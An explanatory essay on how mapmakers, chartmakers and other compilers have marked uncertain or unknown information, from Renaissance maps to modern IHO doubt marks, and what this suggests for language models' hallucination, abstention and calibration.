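# How reference works have marked the limits of knowledge, and what AI can learn from them

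## Reference works, their compilers and the limits of what they knew

A reference work is one that people consult for single facts, usually without reading the rest. Examples include atlases, sea charts, encyclopedias, books of drug doses and field guides to birds. The compiler, the person or body that assembles the work, relies mostly on other people's reports. A mapmaker in London draws a distant coast from ships' logs, and an encyclopedia editor depends on contributors who in turn depend on books.

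Compilers had too much material to verify. In *Too Much to Know* (Rorotoko, 2011), a short account of her book of the same name, the historian Ann Blair notes that one standard work, the *Polyanthea* of Domenico Nani Mirabelli, had reached 2.5 million words by the early seventeenth century, and that the largest reference book of the time exceeded ten million. Compilers copied excerpts from their own reading and added material that others had collected. Theodor Zwinger, a sixteenth-century Swiss compiler, held that the collector's task is "to report in good faith the words and writings of others", according to *Undents, volvelles and Didymus the Brazen-Gutted*, a set of reading notes on Blair's book.

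Even a compiler acting in good faith has to decide what to do when reports conflict. Alexander Dalrymple, the first Hydrographer of the British Admiralty, complained that the materials for a chart often turn out "totally contradictory" (quoted in Van Duzer, 2024, *Some Methods for Indicating Cartographic Uncertainty, Fifteenth through Eighteenth Centuries*). The compiler usually could not go and look. Herman Moll, who published a map of the Arctic in London in the early eighteenth century, presumably never crossed the Arctic Circle, according to van Netten's *Introduction* (2024) to a journal issue on maps and uncertainty. Moll had to decide from his desk how far to believe a Russian draft that joined Nova Zembla, which other charts showed only in part, to the mainland.

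### Five states of an entry

Suppose a compiler in 1790 is writing the entry on Ostrey, an invented island, for a book of sailing directions. The compiler's information about the island falls into five categories.

| State | What the compiler has | On Ostrey |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | An observation that the compiler made or has confirmed | A naval surveyor measured the western harbour at six fathoms, and a second ship's soundings agree |
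| Reported | Someone's word, with no confirmation | A whaling captain describes a freshwater spring near the northern point |
| Disputed | Reports that cannot all be true | One chart puts a reef a mile off the southern point, another puts it three miles off |
| Conjectured | An inference of the compiler's own, with no witness | Cloud gathers over the interior every afternoon, so there is probably a mountain |
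| Unknown | Only the knowledge that an answer must exist | Nobody has sailed along the eastern coast |

Each state attaches to a single statement, and one short entry can contain all five. Gerard Mercator drew this distinction on his world map of 1538. Across the land around the South Pole he wrote, in van Netten's translation, that it was certain that there were lands there but uncertain how many, and where their limits lay. The example is also a warning, because the part he called certain was a conjecture too. It turned out to be correct, but no one saw Antarctica until almost three centuries later.

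The states describe the compiler's evidence and leave open whether the statement is true. The whaling captain's spring may be real, and the harbour may have silted up since the survey. Van Netten observes that Moll drew several Arctic features with no sign of doubt, and that later mapmakers disputed and removed them. Copying can also change a statement's state. If a second compiler copies the mountain on Ostrey but leaves out the remark about the clouds, the copy looks like a report.

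The last row of the table covers only part of what a compiler does not know. Van Netten separates known unknowns, such as the north-east passage to China that Europeans believed in and searched for, from unknown unknowns, such as America for Europeans before Columbus. A compiler can write "unexplored" beside the eastern coast of Ostrey or leave a blank space there, but cannot do either for an island that no one has ever suspected exists.

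### Two errors and what they cost

A compiler can err by printing something false or by leaving out something true. With the same evidence, a compiler who makes fewer errors of one kind will make more of the other. If the compiler of the Ostrey entry requires two witnesses for every claim, they will leave out many sailors' tales, but they will also leave out the spring.

Whether it is worse to print a false statement or omit a true one depends on the statement and on what the reader will do with it. Suppose a detour around a reef that does not exist does a sailor 1 unit of harm, and striking an unmarked reef does 99. If the reef exists with probability *p*, the average harm is 99*p* from leaving it off the chart and 1 − *p* from printing it, so the compiler should print it if *p* exceeds 1%. For a freshwater spring, the threshold is much higher. A crew that is short of water and steers for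 a spring that is not there may die (99 units), whereas a crew that never hears of a real one fills its casks somewhere else (1 unit). The compiler should therefore print the spring only if the probability that it exists exceeds 99%. The figures are invented, but they show that a single standard of proof for the whole book would serve the same sailor badly on either reefs or springs.

A doctor who finds no dose for a small child in a drug book can ask a pharmacist or choose another drug, but a doctor who finds a dose ten times too high may well prescribe it. This is a reason to leave doubtful doses out. But if the book omits a valid warning that two drugs are dangerous together, the doctor is likely to assume the combination is safe, so an omission can mislead as badly as a misprint. Someone who looks up a poet's birthplace in an encyclopedia loses little if it is missing or wrong, and a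 wrong birthplace does harm mainly when many people repeat it.

The AI researchers Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They note that making up the expansion of an acronym does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity limit, and that overstating the limit on a capacity sign is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student study.

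The compiler has to serve all of these readers with one entry and will never meet most of them. This is why it is useful to have some option between printing a doubtful report as fact and leaving it out. A reader who learns that only one captain reported the spring can consider the crew's own water supply when deciding whether to rely on it.

### Why every line looks equally certain

Without such a device, the reader cannot tell a coast that a surveyor measured from one that the mapmaker guessed, because an engraver cuts the same kind of line for both. Van Duzer finds that most early modern mapmakers were content to benefit from the trust that people give to maps on sight, and did nothing to weaken it. He cites the historian Henry Wagner, who wrote that nothing "has such an air of verisimilitude as a map", and J. Paul Goode, for whom a well-drawn map created "an aura of truth and exactness".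 Many mapmakers tried to add to this effect by putting *nova* (new), *accuratissima* (most accurate) or *exactissima* (most exact) in their titles.

Sebastian Münster's maps of South America show how much guesswork a firm outline could hide from a buyer who had only one map. On a world map of 1532, which scholars attribute to him with confidence, the southern half of the continent is a very narrow peninsula. In his 1540 edition of Ptolemy's *Geography*, the map of the Americas gives the continent a rounded southern tip and a huge peninsula that juts west. The world map in the same edition has a great gulf in the north-west and a huge peninsula on the opposite side, pointing east. Van Duzer remarks that one can find almost any shape for the continent on maps from the first half of the sixteenth century.

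Part of the trust seems to come from the conventions of the form. *Elements of Trust in Maps* (Case et al., 2025) argues that mapmakers "dress" their maps in familiar elements, such as a scale and a north arrow, which signal trustworthiness to users. Moll himself judged maps by such elements. He printed the Russian draft of Nova Zembla with a note that, since it had neither latitude nor scale, "we dare not fully depend upon the truth of it". His caution was reasonable, since a draft without a scale probably does not come from a careful survey. But the presence of a scale is weak evidence that a map is accurate, because anyone can add one to a map based on guesswork.

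Van Duzer's article bases the claim that people trust maps on sight on the judgement of experienced historians and geographers, not on experiments with readers. The claim still helps explain why so few compilers volunteered their doubts. Van Duzer quotes two scholars of ignorance, Matthias Gross and Linsey McGoey, who say that admitting ignorance might expose how fragile the rest of the knowledge is, or might make that knowledge more robust. A mapmaker with maps to sell could not be sure which effect an admission would have.

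### Language models and the terms for their errors

A language model is an AI system trained on an enormous body of human writing to produce text, including answers to questions. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) explains that training breaks this writing into words and estimates how probable different sequences of them are. The model can then generate sentences by repeatedly predicting which words come next. Further training, much of it based on people's ratings of the model's output, turns this predictor into an assistant.

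A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, and all three gave wrong answers rather than "I don't know". The answers were "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the name of an investment fund, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

False statements in the training text explain some hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues prove that the first stage of training produces errors even when the text contains none. A model can learn spelling because it has regularities, and the capitals of countries because they come up repeatedly, but an ordinary person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear once or never. In a simplified setting, they show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after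 that stage. A compiler with a single report can keep it and label it as single, but a model at this stage may not be able to reproduce a fact that appeared only once in its training text.

Farrell and colleagues think hallucination is endemic because these models have no conception of truth and falsity, though they accept that practical measures can reduce it. Kalai and colleagues think it results from how developers train and test the models, so developers can change it. Models already differ widely in how often they guess, which supports the second view.

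Abstention means declining to answer all or part of a question because the answer is not known well enough. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, also counts refusals of harmful requests as abstention. It treats abstention as a matter of degree. A model may reply "I don't know", or express uncertainty and still offer a guess. How often models abstain depends in part on how tests score abstention.

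Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the standard example of a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Suppose a language model answers 200 questions, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%. If it is well calibrated, about 90 of the first hundred answers will be right and about 60 of the second hundred. If only 70 of the first hundred are right, the model is overconfident, with 30 errors where its stated confidence implied 10. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. A model that was right half the time and always gave its confidence as 50% would be perfectly calibrated.

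Provenance is the record of where a statement came from and how it changed along the way. For the spring on Ostrey, the record might start with the captain's logbook entry about a trickle after rain, continue with a harbour master's letter, and end with the compiler's phrase "fresh water to be had". A full record would let a reader notice that the final phrase leaves out the rain.

### The model as compiler

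A language model is like a compiler in that both turn other people's writing into answers, usually without direct access to the things described. Farrell and colleagues group large models with library catalogues, internet search and Wikipedia, as technologies that give people access to what others have written, with the added ability to reorganise it. They also deny that such models are intelligent agents, but the comparison with compilers does not depend on that, since it concerns only what happens when someone asks a model for a fact.

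In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three language models compile about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, with no access to outside documents. Another model split articles into single claims and compared each claim with Wikipedia or with pages from 133 selected websites, and a human annotator checked a sample of its verdicts. For gpt-5-mini, on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and was insufficient to judge the remaining 30.5%. Those remaining claims are not necessarily false, since Wikipedia may omit the detail. But the model wrote them in the same fluent prose as the supported ones, much as Münster drew his guesses with the same kind of outline as the coasts that sailors had seen.

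Every reader of an edition sees the same entry, so critics can find a mistake and editors can correct it in the next edition. A language model, by contrast, composes each answer on demand, which leaves an editor no fixed entry to attach a warning to. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and three different dates for his birthday, all of them wrong.

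The other difference is that the compiler of the Ostrey entry can trace the report to its source, by going back to a drawer of letters and finding the captain's name. Training a language model adjusts a very large set of numbers, and it does not store the captain's report among them with the name attached. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026), which proposes a system built on a store of separate claims instead, says that as a result "nothing in the output points at anything". Developers can give a model documents to consult and cite while it answers, but Saeed and Razniewski point out that it then becomes hard to tell which parts of the answer came from the documents and which came from training.

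## Leaving the unknown blank

The simplest way to map a coast that nobody has sailed along, such as the eastern side of Ostrey, is to leave it blank. A mapmaker in Rostock did this in 1505, in an edition of Amerigo Vespucci's letter on the New World. The book's map of the eastern hemisphere has printed coastlines down the south-west and south-east of Africa, with nothing joining them. According to Van Duzer, the mapmaker left the southern coast for someone to draw in by hand once better information arrived. Someone has drawn it in the copy at Rostock's university library.

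Van Duzer considers a gap the clearest way for a mapmaker to signal uncertainty. If an engraver draws a guessed coast in a special style, an inattentive reader may still take it for a real one. A gap avoids that error because it shows no coast at all. The Rostock gap is puzzling, though, because Vasco da Gama had sailed round the Cape of Good Hope in 1497–99, and other mapmakers had drawn the coast well before 1505. The gap marked what one workshop had not found out, but a buyer could easily have taken it for the limit of what Europeans knew.

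Makers of sea charts routinely left out unknown coastlines, as van Netten notes, and makers of world maps later did the same.

### Lists and panels

Abraham Ortelius, who published one of the first modern atlases in Antwerp in 1570, often had names he could not place, whereas the Rostock mapmaker had a place and no facts about it. Ortelius collected the names for his maps of the ancient world from classical authors, many of whom mentioned a town or a people without enough context to locate it. A large panel in the corner of Ortelius's 1586 map of ancient Spain is titled "Several Places in Hispania of Unknown Position". Van Duzer counts 169 names in it: 50 peoples, 112 cities, 2 mountains, 2 rivers and 3 springs. Ortelius explained underneath that he did not know where all these places were but thought it a disadvantage to leave them off the map. He also referred readers to his geographical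 dictionary, which discussed them all.

A reader learns much more from this list than from a gap. It shows that some ancient author named each place and that Ortelius looked for it and failed to find it. A later scholar with a new inscription could start from the list. But such a list takes up space. On Ortelius's map of the Aegean islands, the unplaced names for Euboea take up about as much room as Euboea itself.

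Ortelius also stated the limits of his lists. On his map of Thrace he wrote that he had deliberately left out many names from Byzantine historians, because he did not count those writers among the ancients. Without that note, a reader who could not find a town on the map or in the list might have concluded that no source mentioned it.

Around the year 500, the Chinese physician and scholar Tao Hongjing revised the classical materia medica, a catalogue of medicinal substances, and gave a separate class to drugs that had a name but were not in use. This preserved the names for later readers without implying that physicians knew what to do with the drugs.

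Mapmakers who did not want to admit a gap in their knowledge could cover it with an ornament. Cartouches, the decorated panels that hold titles and notes, can go wherever the mapmaker needs them. A cartouche on Ortelius's map of biblical geography, in the 1603 edition of his atlas, published five years after his death, covers the part of Africa where the map would otherwise have to show the sources of the Nile. Van Duzer finds this remarkable because the panel is about a different uncertainty, the rival sites that scholars had proposed for the biblical port of Ophir. Gerard Mercator's world map of 1569 has a large cartouche over the interior of North America, and other mapmakers copied the idea long afterwards.

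Mapmakers covered the unknown in other ways too. Van Netten points out in *Known unknowns in the North* that clouds hide the top of the world on the Contarini-Rosselli world map of 1506. The Swedish scholar Olaus Magnus, who did not know how far Greenland extended, let the frame of his 1539 map cut it off.

Van Netten argues that a mapmaker who covers a region also draws attention to it. That seems right for readers who already suspect that something is hidden or have a second map to compare. Someone with only Ortelius's map would probably have seen a handsome panel in Africa and not wondered about the Nile. Johannes Ruysch did better in 1507 when he put a scroll over the unknown west coast of the New World but also wrote on the map that Portuguese ships had not yet found the continent's southern end.

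### Drawing it anyway

The alternative was to fill the gap, and the largest example is the southern continent, the land around the South Pole whose existence Mercator called certain in 1538. The French mathematician Oronce Fine labelled it as recently found but not yet completely known on his 1531 world map, but he also gave it a coastline, mountains and rivers. He named two of its regions, one apparently after a passage in Pliny the Elder.

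Van Netten uses the historian Carla Lois's term "verisimilitude" for this practice of filling an unknown region with the kinds of features that known regions have. The practice has some logic, since a continent very probably has rivers. But a mapmaker has to draw each river in a particular place, and Fine had no evidence for any of the places he chose.

Mercator was only slightly more careful in 1569. He drew a clear outline for the continent and covered the interior with cartouches so that he did not have to fill it in. Ortelius's world map of 1570 labels the continent "Southland not yet known" but still gives it a full coastline. Ortelius noted on the front that it was uncertain whether New Guinea was an island or part of the Southland. He was franker on the back of the sheet, especially in the Dutch edition, writing that people knew little about the Southland and thought New Guinea was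 part of it. A reader who never turned the sheet over missed some of these doubts.

Joan Blaeu of Amsterdam found a neater solution on his enormous world map of 1648. He included the imaginary continent's name, with the word *incognita*, but drew no coast. This showed that he still believed the land existed but did not know its shape. Some scholars have praised Blaeu as one of the first to leave the continent out, but Van Netten points out that only the coast is missing.

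### Sanson's Africa and d'Anville's

These mapmakers were all dealing with regions that nobody had yet described well, but on maps of Africa, geographers removed detail that their predecessors had included. The usual example is a pair of maps from Paris called *Afrique*, both by royal geographers. Nicolas Sanson published his in 1650, when European maps of the African interior were full of rivers, mountains, kingdoms and cities. Jean-Baptiste Bourguignon d'Anville published his in 1749 and left large parts of the interior white.

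The usual explanation for the blanks is that standards rose. In *Mapping, Remapping and Unmapping*, Podolsky (2026) describes d'Anville as a geographer who stayed in Paris, cross-checked conflicting reports and insisted on contemporary evidence for every town. The novelist Joseph Conrad gave the popular version in 1924, when he wrote that mapmaking had become "an honest occupation" from the mid-eighteenth century and had replaced Africa's imaginary wonders with white paper. The Library of Congress (2023) credits d'Anville with beginning the tradition of large blanks, although Guillaume Delisle had started in the same direction half a century earlier. The British geographer James Rennell continued the tradition, but he also drew the Mountains of Kong, a range that does not exist.

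Historians often support this account with four lines of verse from 1733, in which Jonathan Swift mocks geographers who fill the gaps in their maps of Africa with "Savage-Pictures" and put elephants where they have no towns. Mapping as Process' *A Misunderstood Quatrain* (2018) rejects this evidence. The lines come from a satire on bad poetry, and the speaker is a cynical old hack comparing padded verses to padded maps. Elephants also live in Africa, so an elephant on a map of the continent records something true.

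The same essay traces the fame of d'Anville's map to a 1938 textbook by the geographer Erwin Raisz. Raisz set the map beside a crowded one from 1658, which he misidentified, and argued that Dutch mapmakers had worked for money and d'Anville for scientific reputation. But commercial mapmakers kept decorating their maps into the twentieth century. Comparing two maps can show that mapmakers removed detail from the interior, but it can't explain why they did.

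Hellström (2024), in *A New New World*, rejects the usual explanation. He finds that eighteenth-century geographers argued eloquently for leaving uncertain knowledge off maps, but faced the same conflicting reports as their predecessors. Blanks had long been common on maps of the Americas, and the new step was to leave them in a part of the Old World that had already been mapped. Hellström's companion essay, *The Biggest, the Most Blank of the World's Blank Spaces*, adds what he thinks may be the most obvious flaw in the usual explanation. Geographers who said that only certain knowledge belonged on a map still included uncertain and disputed reports when they personally found the source credible. They also had no better surveys than seventeenth-century geographers, since neither group had been to Africa. According to the map dealer Geographicus, d'Anville kept Ptolemy's Mountains of the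 Moon, the legendary source of the Nile, and only drew them less boldly than earlier mapmakers had.

These objections are not equally strong. The lack of new surveys counts against the idea that better instruments cleared the map, but not against the idea that better criticism did, because a geographer can raise his standards just by comparing reports more strictly. D'Anville's exceptions for sources he trusted are not damning either, since a compiler who cannot visit a place has to trust someone. The important question is whether the reports he rejected were worse than the ones he kept.

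Hellström's *Unmapping Africa* (2021), the web page of a research project that ended in 2025, answers that question in its final report. After studying d'Anville's drafts, notes and letters, Hellström concludes that geographers generally trusted reports about the northern interior and increasingly distrusted those about the south, a division between Arabic or Islamic Africa and Black Africa. He rejects the explanation that they discarded the poor data and kept the good. He thinks personal biography and a new taste in how maps should look also mattered.

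A defender of d'Anville might reply that a scholar in Paris could compare written Arabic geographies with one another but could not check an oral account that way. Hellström leaves open whether the geographers were prejudiced against Black Africans, oral culture, or both. The difference matters for the usual account because preferring written sources is at least a crude standard of evidence, unlike preferring informants by race. Until someone settles this, it seems fair to say that standards did change and that geographers applied them unevenly.

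Hellström also writes that no other region was ever mapped and then unmapped, but the Arctic looks like a counterexample. Relying on a lost medieval book, Ruysch and Mercator had drawn a great black rock at the North Pole with four large islands around it. The map from Willem Barentsz's last Arctic voyage, printed in 1598, shows nothing above 80 degrees north except the words *Polus Arcticus*. Van Netten calls this the start of the unmapping of the North Pole. The map did come after people had gone to look, but Barentsz did not reach the Pole and could not have checked everything the map leaves out.

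Erasing earlier claims loses information, unlike leaving a gap where there were none. Someone who bought the 1749 map could not tell a kingdom that d'Anville had removed from a place that no one had ever reported. A list like Ortelius's would have kept the names. The library record for d'Anville's *Afrique* mentions descriptive notes on the sheet, so he did not rely on white space alone, but a map about a metre square cannot have had room for notes on everything that a century of mapmakers had put there.

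The blanks didn't harm d'Anville's career, and admitting ignorance seems to have added to his authority. *Specifying Ignorance in Eighteenth-Century Cartography* (2016), a chapter about him, calls the practice "a Powerful Way to Promote the Geographer's Work" in its title.

### Empty paper and empty land

Earlier scholars, whose work Hellström summarises, made the more serious charge that the blanks helped Europeans to think of the African interior as a no-man's-land waiting for exploration and conquest. World History Sources, a teaching site, points out that people lived throughout Africa in the 1600s, and that blanks on maps of the period reflect the limits of European knowledge and curiosity.

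Rennell shows how easily the two ideas can be confused. In 1790 he published a map for an association that promoted exploration of the African interior, and he warned the public that even an improved map would look "meagre and vacant in the extreme". He gave two reasons, quoted in Mapping as Process. Deserts surrounded the habitable places and left no room for the usual number of towns, and the courses of the rivers were doubtful for lack of information. Empty land and missing information therefore both appeared as blank space on the map.

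Conrad, the most famous reader of the blanks, remembered putting his finger on the white middle of a map of Africa in 1868, when he was about ten, and saying "When I grow up I will go there." He went about a quarter of a century later. His story is good evidence that a blank could attract someone, but weaker evidence that readers thought the land was empty, which the charge depends on. He was also recalling his childhood forty years later.

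The same suspicion applies to much older maps. Giovanni Battista Ramusio's 1565 map of north-eastern North America has a giant white area labelled *Parte Incognita*, "unknown part". Nelson (2020) notes in *Parts unknown* that Ramusio knew people lived there. Nelson thinks that ignorance and the deliberate omission of people can be hard to tell apart on a map, and that real ignorance helps sustain the convenient fiction that the land is empty.

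In d'Anville's defense, he drew his map more than a century before the European powers divided Africa among themselves, and he did not choose how their citizens would read it. Podolsky quotes Hellström on a "curious overlap" between the blanks and imperial ambitions, but this overlap does not show that either caused the other.

Critics have also accused the geographers of using only European sources, and Hellström rejects this as firmly as he rejects the usual account. For example, *Dos livros-navios aos livros-mapas* (Furtado, 2021) shows that d'Anville based three earlier maps of southern Africa, from 1731 and 1732, on reports by Portuguese travellers and Dutch East India Company agents. The travellers wrote down what they saw and what Africans told them about regions they could not reach. One of d'Anville's main sources was a manuscript by Antonio Cavazzi, a missionary who had spent thirteen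 years in Angola and the neighbouring kingdoms.

Those maps also complicate the link between blanks and conquest, because what they showed served an empire. The project's patron was dom Luís da Cunha, a Portuguese ambassador in Paris. Portugal was then in dispute with the Dutch over African trade, above all the slave trade, and da Cunha needed names and places on the map to publicise how early the Portuguese had made their conquests. Furtado adds that the Africans who had shared their knowledge could not foresee how Europeans would use it, and that this use often harmed them in the end. Appearing on a European map could harm a people, as could vanishing from one, so a fuller map in 1749 would not obviously have protected anyone, though the uneven trust is harder to excuse.

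### What the reader of a blank cannot tell

Suppose a captain opens a chart of Ostrey and finds the eastern side blank. If nobody has ever surveyed that coast, he should approach it slowly and take soundings. If only this chart's compiler lacked the information, he should buy another chart. If there are no reefs or harbours to report, he can sail on. The blank looks the same in all three cases, and a wrong guess could wreck his ship. A language model that replies "I don't know" can similarly leave its user unsure whether to look elsewhere.

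The historical blanks include all three. The southern coast of Africa is blank in the Rostock book because one mapmaker lacked information that other people had. Nobody in Europe could have filled in the region around the North Pole on the 1598 map. Some of the white on Rennell's map of Africa stood for desert, where he believed there were few towns to show.

Blanks on maps can have other causes too. Richard Horwood's 1790s map of London left the interior of the Tower blank because the authorities had refused him permission to survey it, according to the map dealers Bryars & Bryars in *Filling In The Blanks*. In *Interesting and Uninteresting Unknowns*, Giovannetti-Singh (2024) finds that mapmakers in the Netherlands and colonial mapmakers at the Cape of Good Hope were interested in different unknowns because their political positions and material interests differed. A region might therefore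 stay vague because nobody had cared to ask about it. The summary of *Le blanc des cartes* (2024), a French book about blanks on maps, also lists oversight and the deliberate hiding of people for political or cultural ends.

A label such as *Parte Incognita* in the white space removes some of the ambiguity, because readers have no reason to think that the land stops there or has no features. They still cannot tell who lacks the knowledge. Ortelius's lists come closer to showing this, because he named the body of writing he had searched and said what he had left out of it.

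Readers also fill in blanks themselves. On his map of the Arctic, first published in 1638, Blaeu left out the eastern coastline of Nova Zembla, which no one he trusted had charted. Maps of this period were usually printed in black and white and coloured later by hand. Van Netten reports that in some of the coloured copies, someone has joined Nova Zembla to the mainland of Asia.

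## Marking a single entry as doubtful

A doubt mark is a sign or phrase that a compiler attaches to a single entry to show that it is unconfirmed. It lets a mapmaker include reports about a coast that would be lost if the coast were left blank. If a chart of Ostrey shows a shoal off the northern point with "reported" beside it, a captain can steer clear of the shoal without having to believe it exists.

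### Surveyed towns and a line of crosses

Jacob van Deventer used a system of this kind on his 1543 map of the duchy of Gelderland in the Low Countries. He worked from accurate surveys of towns, castles, monasteries and rivers, but he had not been able to survey everywhere. He put a small circle with a dot in it at each place he had surveyed and left the others unmarked. Van Duzer finds that most of the unmarked places are in the east of the map.

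Van Deventer explained the sign in a panel in the lower left corner, in Latin and more fully in Dutch. He admitted that he had placed the unmarked towns less accurately because measurements were not freely available everywhere, but said he had still placed them better than earlier mapmakers had. The admission is usefully narrow, since it concerns only where the towns are and gives readers no reason to doubt that they exist.

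His circle marks the entries he was sure of, so it is the reverse of a doubt mark. If an engraver forgets the circle at a surveyed town, readers will trust a good position too little, which does not do much harm. Forgetting a doubt mark would lead them to trust a bad position too much. Marking the checked entries therefore seems safer, though it is a lot of work on a map where the compiler has checked nearly everything.

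Captain John Smith, a leader of the English colony at Jamestown, drew a boundary instead of marking each place. On his 1612 map of Virginia, a line of small crosses runs east from the north-western edge and then south around Chesapeake Bay. The legend reads, "To the crosses has bin discouerd, what beyond is by relation". "By relation" means from other people's reports. The crosses take up almost no room, and they separate every river and village that Smith's party had explored from those they had only heard about. But they could not show whether Smith trusted one report from beyond the line more than another.

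Another explorer's map uses numbered lists instead of a line. Andrés Salgado, who had joined an expedition to Peru in 1650–51, presented the Spanish Crown with a report and a manuscript map. One list on the map gives 27 towns, rivers and mining sites that the expedition had explored. Another gives 21 places under the heading *Tierra de noticia*, land known by tidings. A reader has to look up each number to see which parts of the map are hearsay. Van Duzer points out that Salgado had a motive for being candid. He was asking for permission to go back, and the unexplored places included Paititi, an alleged Inca city of gold.

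Few mapmakers used signs like these, and Smith himself used nothing similar on his map of New England four years later.

### Keys that got lost

In 1618 the Dutch mapmaker Jodocus Hondius published a copy of Smith's map of Virginia. He copied the crosses but labelled them *Lucubrationes Anglorum*, which means "nocturnal studies of the English". Printers reissued his map many times with this wrong explanation, so many readers must have seen the crosses with no way of knowing that the rivers beyond them were hearsay.

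Hondius may just have struggled with Smith's English. But Matthäus Merian included a version of the map in a book of voyages in 1627, with a German legend that gives the right meaning. Merian also added that the reports from beyond the crosses came from the inhabitants. When a sign's meaning depends on a sentence in the corner of the sheet, a copyist who misunderstands that sentence can lose the meaning of the sign.

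On his world maps of 1546, 1550 and 1553, the French mapmaker Pierre Desceliers used a standard pattern for coasts he was unsure of, including the western coast of South America and the northern coast of Asia. He drew a series of headlands with rivers between them, and often labelled a river only "R." A copyist who traced the coast would have copied the pattern too, and with it the sign of doubt. But the pattern also looks like a plausible coast, so an inattentive reader could miss the doubt.

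Modern sea charts use a similar method for some shoals. National hydrographic offices produce the charts, and the International Hydrographic Organization, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard for them, *S-4 Part B* (2021). Where an office knows of a shoal only from sources such as satellite images, the standard calls for a patch of colour with no outline, because an outline would imply that the shoal's extent is known. The standard also provides a note to print on the chart, which explains where the information came from and warns that there may be other dangers.

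### Five abbreviations on sea charts

Chartmakers have long marked individual rocks and wrecks as doubtful. The geographer John Krygier reproduces a 1957 American key to chart symbols that lists "Position doubtful" and "Existence doubtful". The IHO standard now has five such marks.

| Mark | Meaning | When the chartmaker uses it |
|---|---|---|
| PA | Position approximate | Nobody has accurately determined where the shoal, wreck or other object is, or the object does not stay in one place |
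| PD | Position doubtful | People have reported the object in various positions, and nobody has confirmed any of them |
| ED | Existence doubtful | The chart shows a dangerous object whose existence has come into question, but nobody has adequately disproved it |
| SD | Sounding doubtful | The water over a shoal or rock may be shallower than the chart shows, but its position is not in doubt |
| Rep | Reported, but not confirmed | Someone has reported a danger that no survey has confirmed; the year of the report may follow, as in Rep (1973) |

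The marks are useful because each one shows which part of the entry is doubtful. A navigator who sees SD knows where the rock is but can't rely on the charted depth, and one who sees PA should give the wreck a wider berth. The disputed reef off Ostrey would get PD, because the two charts disagree only about how far out it lies. A chartmaker can also combine marks, such as adding PA to a reported rock if the crew that reported it was unsure of the ship's position.

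PA is less precise than the others because it covers both a wreck that nobody has located accurately and an object that moves. A navigator can treat the two alike, but a surveyor cannot, because one good survey would settle the wreck's position, while the moving object's surveyed position would soon be out of date.

The year after Rep lets navigators judge for themselves how doubtful a report is, even if the hydrographic office never looks at the entry again. According to the standard, a report becomes more dubious as it ages without confirmation, especially in busy waters. If a thousand ships have passed a rock reported in 1973 and none has sighted it, the rock probably is not there, but fifty years without a sighting means very little in a sea that hardly anyone visits.

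Rep also tells a navigator something about the surrounding water. Reported depths usually come from areas with poor surveys or none, so there may be other shoals nearby that no one has reported. (Charts have a separate system for rating whole areas, called zones of confidence.)

The key to these marks is in a separate booklet of symbols, and the standard advises that a reported depth should not normally need an explanatory note on the chart. That would not have worked for Smith, whose crosses appeared on one map. It works for nautical charts because a navigator can learn the marks once and then read them on a chart from any country. IHO (2018) recommends a single set of abbreviations for all nautical charts, and the standard forbids offices to translate the doubt marks or write them out in full.

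### The dispute over "doubtful"

Until a few years ago, the IHO's definitions of two of the marks overlapped. A "reported danger" was one whose existence nobody had confirmed, and "existence doubtful" applied to a possible rock or shoal whose existence nobody had established. A chartmaker who knew what the letters stood for could therefore have used either mark for a newly reported rock.

In 2013 an IHO working group was revising the wording, partly because of news about Sandy Island, a charted island that did not exist. Rob Heeley of NOAA, the agency that charts American waters, objected to the definition of ED. IHO's *Existence Doubtful (ED)* (2014) reprints his comments. Heeley used Rep for a danger he found believable but no trusted survey had confirmed, such as a wreck reported by a British warship. He used ED when he had good reason to think the object was not there but could not prove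 it. His example was a charted wreck, supposedly two metres below the surface, that large ships kept sailing over.

Heeley suspected that "doubtful" meant different things on the two sides of the Atlantic. The Oxford dictionary gave "not known with certainty" as one of its meanings, which fits any new report. To American chartmakers the word meant "improbable". He imagined a chartmaker using it in the first sense and a captain reading it in the second. A sailor reports a real rock, and the office marks it ED because nobody has confirmed it. A month later, the captain of a cruise ship takes the mark to mean that the rock probably doesn't exist, and ignores it.

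The working group's chair first suggested adding "improbable" to the definition of ED ("existence doubtful"). The chair of another IHO group, on data quality, preferred to drop ED altogether. This chair argued that offices should mark an object Rep ("reported") if it was not doubtful enough to remove, and that no captain would risk a ship by sailing over something marked ED anyway. The working group's chair later agreed and in January 2014 proposed retiring ED, leaving mariners to judge how likely a reported danger was.

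Captains' reasons to treat the two marks differently depend on how much harm a detour does. Suppose a captain takes Rep to mean a 50% chance that a rock exists and ED to mean a 5% chance. At the 1% threshold from the earlier reef example, the captain should go round both rocks, so the distinction is useless. But if the rock is in a narrow channel and going round it takes a day, a needless detour might do 11 units of harm instead of 1, against 99 for striking the rock. The threshold rises to 10%, and the captain should avoid the rock marked Rep but can reasonably sail over the one marked ED. The data-quality chair was right about open water. ED gives captains useful information in places where detours do more harm, and these are also the places where Heeley's misunderstanding would be most likely to sink a ship.

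The group decided to keep both marks and asked for clearer definitions. Ben Timmerman, a Dutch member, had pointed out that ED is hard to replace when a new survey does not find a charted shoal but cannot rule it out. Without ED, the office would have to delete a shoal that may be there or go on showing it unchanged.

After three more meetings without progress, the United States proposed a new definition in IHO's *Existence Doubtful Definition/Guidance* (2018). Chartmakers would use Rep for a new, unconfirmed danger, and ED for a danger already on the chart that has been questioned but not disproved. This seems better than arguing about how improbable "doubtful" is, because two chartmakers who may disagree about the odds that a rock exists can easily agree on whether it is already on the chart.

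The proposal also recommended dropping the word *vigia*, an old name for a doubtful danger. The chart standard had used it for ED and the IHO's own dictionary had used it for reported dangers, which encouraged people to think the two were the same.

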